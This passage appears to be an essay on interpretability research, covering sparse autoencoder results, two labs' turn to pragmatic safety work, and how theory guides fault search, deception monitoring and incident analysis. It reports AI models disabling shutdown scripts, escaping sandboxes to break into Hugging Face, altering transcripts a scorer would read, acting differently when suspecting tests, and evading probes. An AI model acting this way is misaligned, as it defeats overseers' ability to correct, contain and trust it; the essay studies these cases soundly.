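Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues generated texts with and without each of 500 concepts. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the SAE did, including logistic regression on activations and asking a language model. They also tried to make a model bring a concept into fluent, relevant answers. Prompting and fine-tuning both worked better than turning up the SAE latent that best predicted the concept.

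Peng and colleagues attribute the detection results to the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which contains less information than the original activation. This can't be the whole explanation, since discarding information sometimes helps a classifier by removing distractions. For that reason, the Google DeepMind team predicted that a probe using a few SAE latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but it reports that this was largely false. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget chosen knowledge. One study found them better for detecting personal information, but not when all the data were in English. The DeepMind team decided to put less work into SAEs but still recommended them for discovery.

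To find out what makes people click on news headlines, Rajiv Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, prompting and other methods, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

In another case, a team at Anthropic studied how a model writes a rhyming couplet. When the first line ended in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, so the model seemed to be planning its rhyme. The team confirmed this by intervening on the model.

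An unreliable latent does less harm when researchers use it to generate hypotheses than when they use it as a detector. Suppose a latent for surprise is active on only 60% of surprising headlines. As a detector, it would miss the other 40%. But if it leads researchers to hypothesize that surprise attracts clicks, they can label every headline for surprise and test the hypothesis directly, without the latent.

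Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well SAEs rediscover concepts that people already have. They trained an SAE without labels on the activations of an image model, then checked whether single latents matched objects that people had labelled in a separate collection of pictures. They did the same with three older methods:

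| Method | Mean average precision | Classes recovered |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| SAE | 0.224 | 26.4% |

Average precision is high if the parts of images that most activate a latent show the object. A class counts as recovered if its best match has an average precision of at least 0.3. The SAE did much better than the alternatives but still missed nearly three quarters of the classes. It had an advantage over PCA because it had 16,384 latents that might match an object, against 256 principal components. That difference can't fully explain the SAE's better results, because k-means also had 16,384 clusters and did worst.

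The same team then looked for traits that distinguish butterfly subspecies that mimic one another. They ranked the latents by twice the distance between each latent's AUROC and 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.9 or 0.1 scores 0.8, and one no better than guessing scores 0. Latents near the top matched traits that experts already use. Training the SAE required no labels, but ranking its latents required the subspecies of each butterfly, just as Movva's team needed the number of clicks. Both teams selected a few latents from thousands based on the question they wanted to answer.

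These results support the division of labour, but they don't show that SAEs can find concepts people lack. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when a researcher can't say beforehand that it answers the question, so the concept may be as familiar as surprise or a rabbit. Beattie and colleagues leave the search for new scientific phenomena to future work. An unfamiliar concept would be hard to recognize, because a language model describes each latent in ordinary words and might give it a misleadingly familiar name. The argument for holding theory back is most interesting for such concepts, but it has the least evidence there.

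Peng and colleagues don't rule out SAEs for known concepts either, and cite newer methods that do better there, especially when cost matters.

### Two laboratories change course

The DeepMind team used to aim to reverse-engineer models completely. In its December 2025 post, it announced a "pragmatic" approach, which starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI. The team then picks a proxy task, which can be measured on today's models and should track progress on the problem, and tries the simplest methods first.

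Its main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarizes the figures. Across 100 scenarios built to tempt it, the model never took the misaligned action, but in over 80% of them it said it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then steered it away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. Some of these directions were as simple as the difference between calling a scenario fictional and calling it real. With steering, the model mentioned tests less often. Some directions also raised the rate of misaligned actions to 8–9%, though in most settings it was 5% or less. Random directions had neither effect. Directions found with SAEs did no better than the simple ones, despite years of work on SAEs.

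The interpretation of the experiment is less certain. Google DeepMind describes the model as choosing the most ethical action in order to pass the test. According to Henry, Anthropic thinks that noticing the test mostly reminded the model of its principles. The direction might also have contained something related to misbehavior and so caused the actions itself. The DeepMind team doubts this but thinks it is important to check.

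On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team announced that it was also moving away from taking networks apart. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates more on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He cites the growing amount that models can work out without writing it down, which OpenAI has also reported for GPT-6 Astra, and the need to investigate real misbehavior. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team will continue basic research on how models think and generalize.

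The two decisions are evidence that complete decomposition is not close to being useful. They are weaker evidence that it can't work, because both companies have to make decisions about powerful models now. The DeepMind team says it particularly values research that would be useful if human-level AI arrived within two to five years. A university department that expected human-level AI to take decades could accept the same results and still choose to pursue complete decomposition.

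### Does choosing a problem first bring in a theory?

Choosing a problem commits a team to a view of what matters, but not necessarily of what is inside the model. Researchers can decide to work on lying without assuming that a model has a single feature for it. To use a proxy task, they also have to say which replies are lies and assume that today's models resemble the future ones they are worried about.

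Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get an excellent score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team recommends looking regularly for ways a task might diverge from its real goal. It also thinks researchers could reasonably postpone work on lie detection until they have better natural examples.

The team's experience with SAEs also supports a narrower lesson than the team draws. The team spent much of 2024 trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with few latents, and says it learned little in the first half of that year about whether SAEs were useful. But that work had a measurable target, reconstruction error, so its failure is more a reason to distrust a poor measure than to distrust open-ended research.

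A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Asking researchers to explain their impact in advance may therefore steer them away from the most important discoveries. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to compete on metrics with methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever beat those methods, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model.

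The DeepMind team concedes that undirected work may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but its members disagree about how much of it to do. They want some researchers to keep doing it, but suspect that too many already prefer it because it is more fun. They usually compromise by exploring freely for about two weeks and then looking for a prediction that would test what they found.

Some of their own best examples support a looser rule. Obeso and Ferrando weren't looking for latents that recognize names. The Sonnet experiment began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. A third project started from the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and took a month or two to find a direction that seemed to represent it. The researchers arrived at a practical test only after finding this direction. The test was whether strengthening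 it makes a model harder to manipulate. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project before then.

In the Sonnet case, if the researchers had set a target and searched for the direction that produced the most misbehavior, they could have created misbehavior instead of uncovering it.

These are success stories, and nobody has counted the explorations that found nothing useful. Lindsey's group also gets early access to new models, where there is more left to find. Still, these successes are a good reason to keep funding some work without a target, provided the researchers eventually make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

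### Searching, monitoring and explaining

Theory should enter at a different point in each of three common tasks:

| | Searching for unknown faults | Monitoring a known fault | Explaining an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| When theory should enter | When choosing which patterns to pursue | Before building the detector | After listing rival explanations, before testing them |
| Error if too early | Finding only expected faults | Fixing a definition that omits important cases | Settling on the first plausible story |
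| Error if too late | Collecting curiosities and coincidences | Defining the fault as whatever the detector catches | Fitting a story to the record |
| Independent check | Training data or new behavior | Cases written by another team | Rerunning the model with one thing changed |

In a search for unknown faults, even a rough question helps. The DeepMind team read through records of Gemini 3 Pro's training and found the work much less productive until it had a tentative aim, such as finding strange behavior. It then found signs of frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". A more specific aim can be too narrow. After Anthropic's audit of the model with a planted goal, researchers who knew the goal compared eight techniques. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* reports that examining the data and examining SAE latents worked best, while keyword searches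 required knowing what to look for.

The check should not depend on the tool that suggested the fault. The faulty translations in Claude's training data met this condition.

For *monitoring*, the definition should come first because someone has to decide what an alarm means. It should be open to revision in light of new cases, but not to improve the detector's score. Another team should write test cases in which the fault occurs without its likely confounders, and the confounders without the fault. They should also run the detector on ordinary use. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of honest replies. In a million replies, it would catch 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare the fault is.

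The monitored model may change too. Henry cites an experiment in which researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. A monitor is therefore safer when used with others that fail for different reasons. Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, describes the hope as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other methods to fill the gaps.

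*Explaining an incident* requires rival explanations that predict different things. While solving math problems in one test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro learned that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked not to resist, which looked like self-preservation. Google DeepMind read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two incompatible instructions. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

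That result is evidence against a strong drive to survive, but a weak drive might also give way to a firmer instruction. A sharper test would keep the conflict but replace the shutdown with something harmless, such as an order to switch to another task. The model should still resist sometimes if it was confused, but not if it was resisting only to survive. Confusion may not explain resistance in other models, since some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even after the clarification.

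Investigators can't always run such tests. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Henry's account, researchers from two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had tried to alter these records because they thought a scorer would read them, and they had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. METR could not query the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators therefore couldn't test their explanations by changing one circumstance and watching what that model did.

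A company can preserve the model after an incident, but it can't feasibly store everything the model computed at the time. Henry suggests running probes for specific concepts while models work. Investigators would then have a record that doesn't depend on what the models wrote, but it would cover only the concepts someone chose before the incident.
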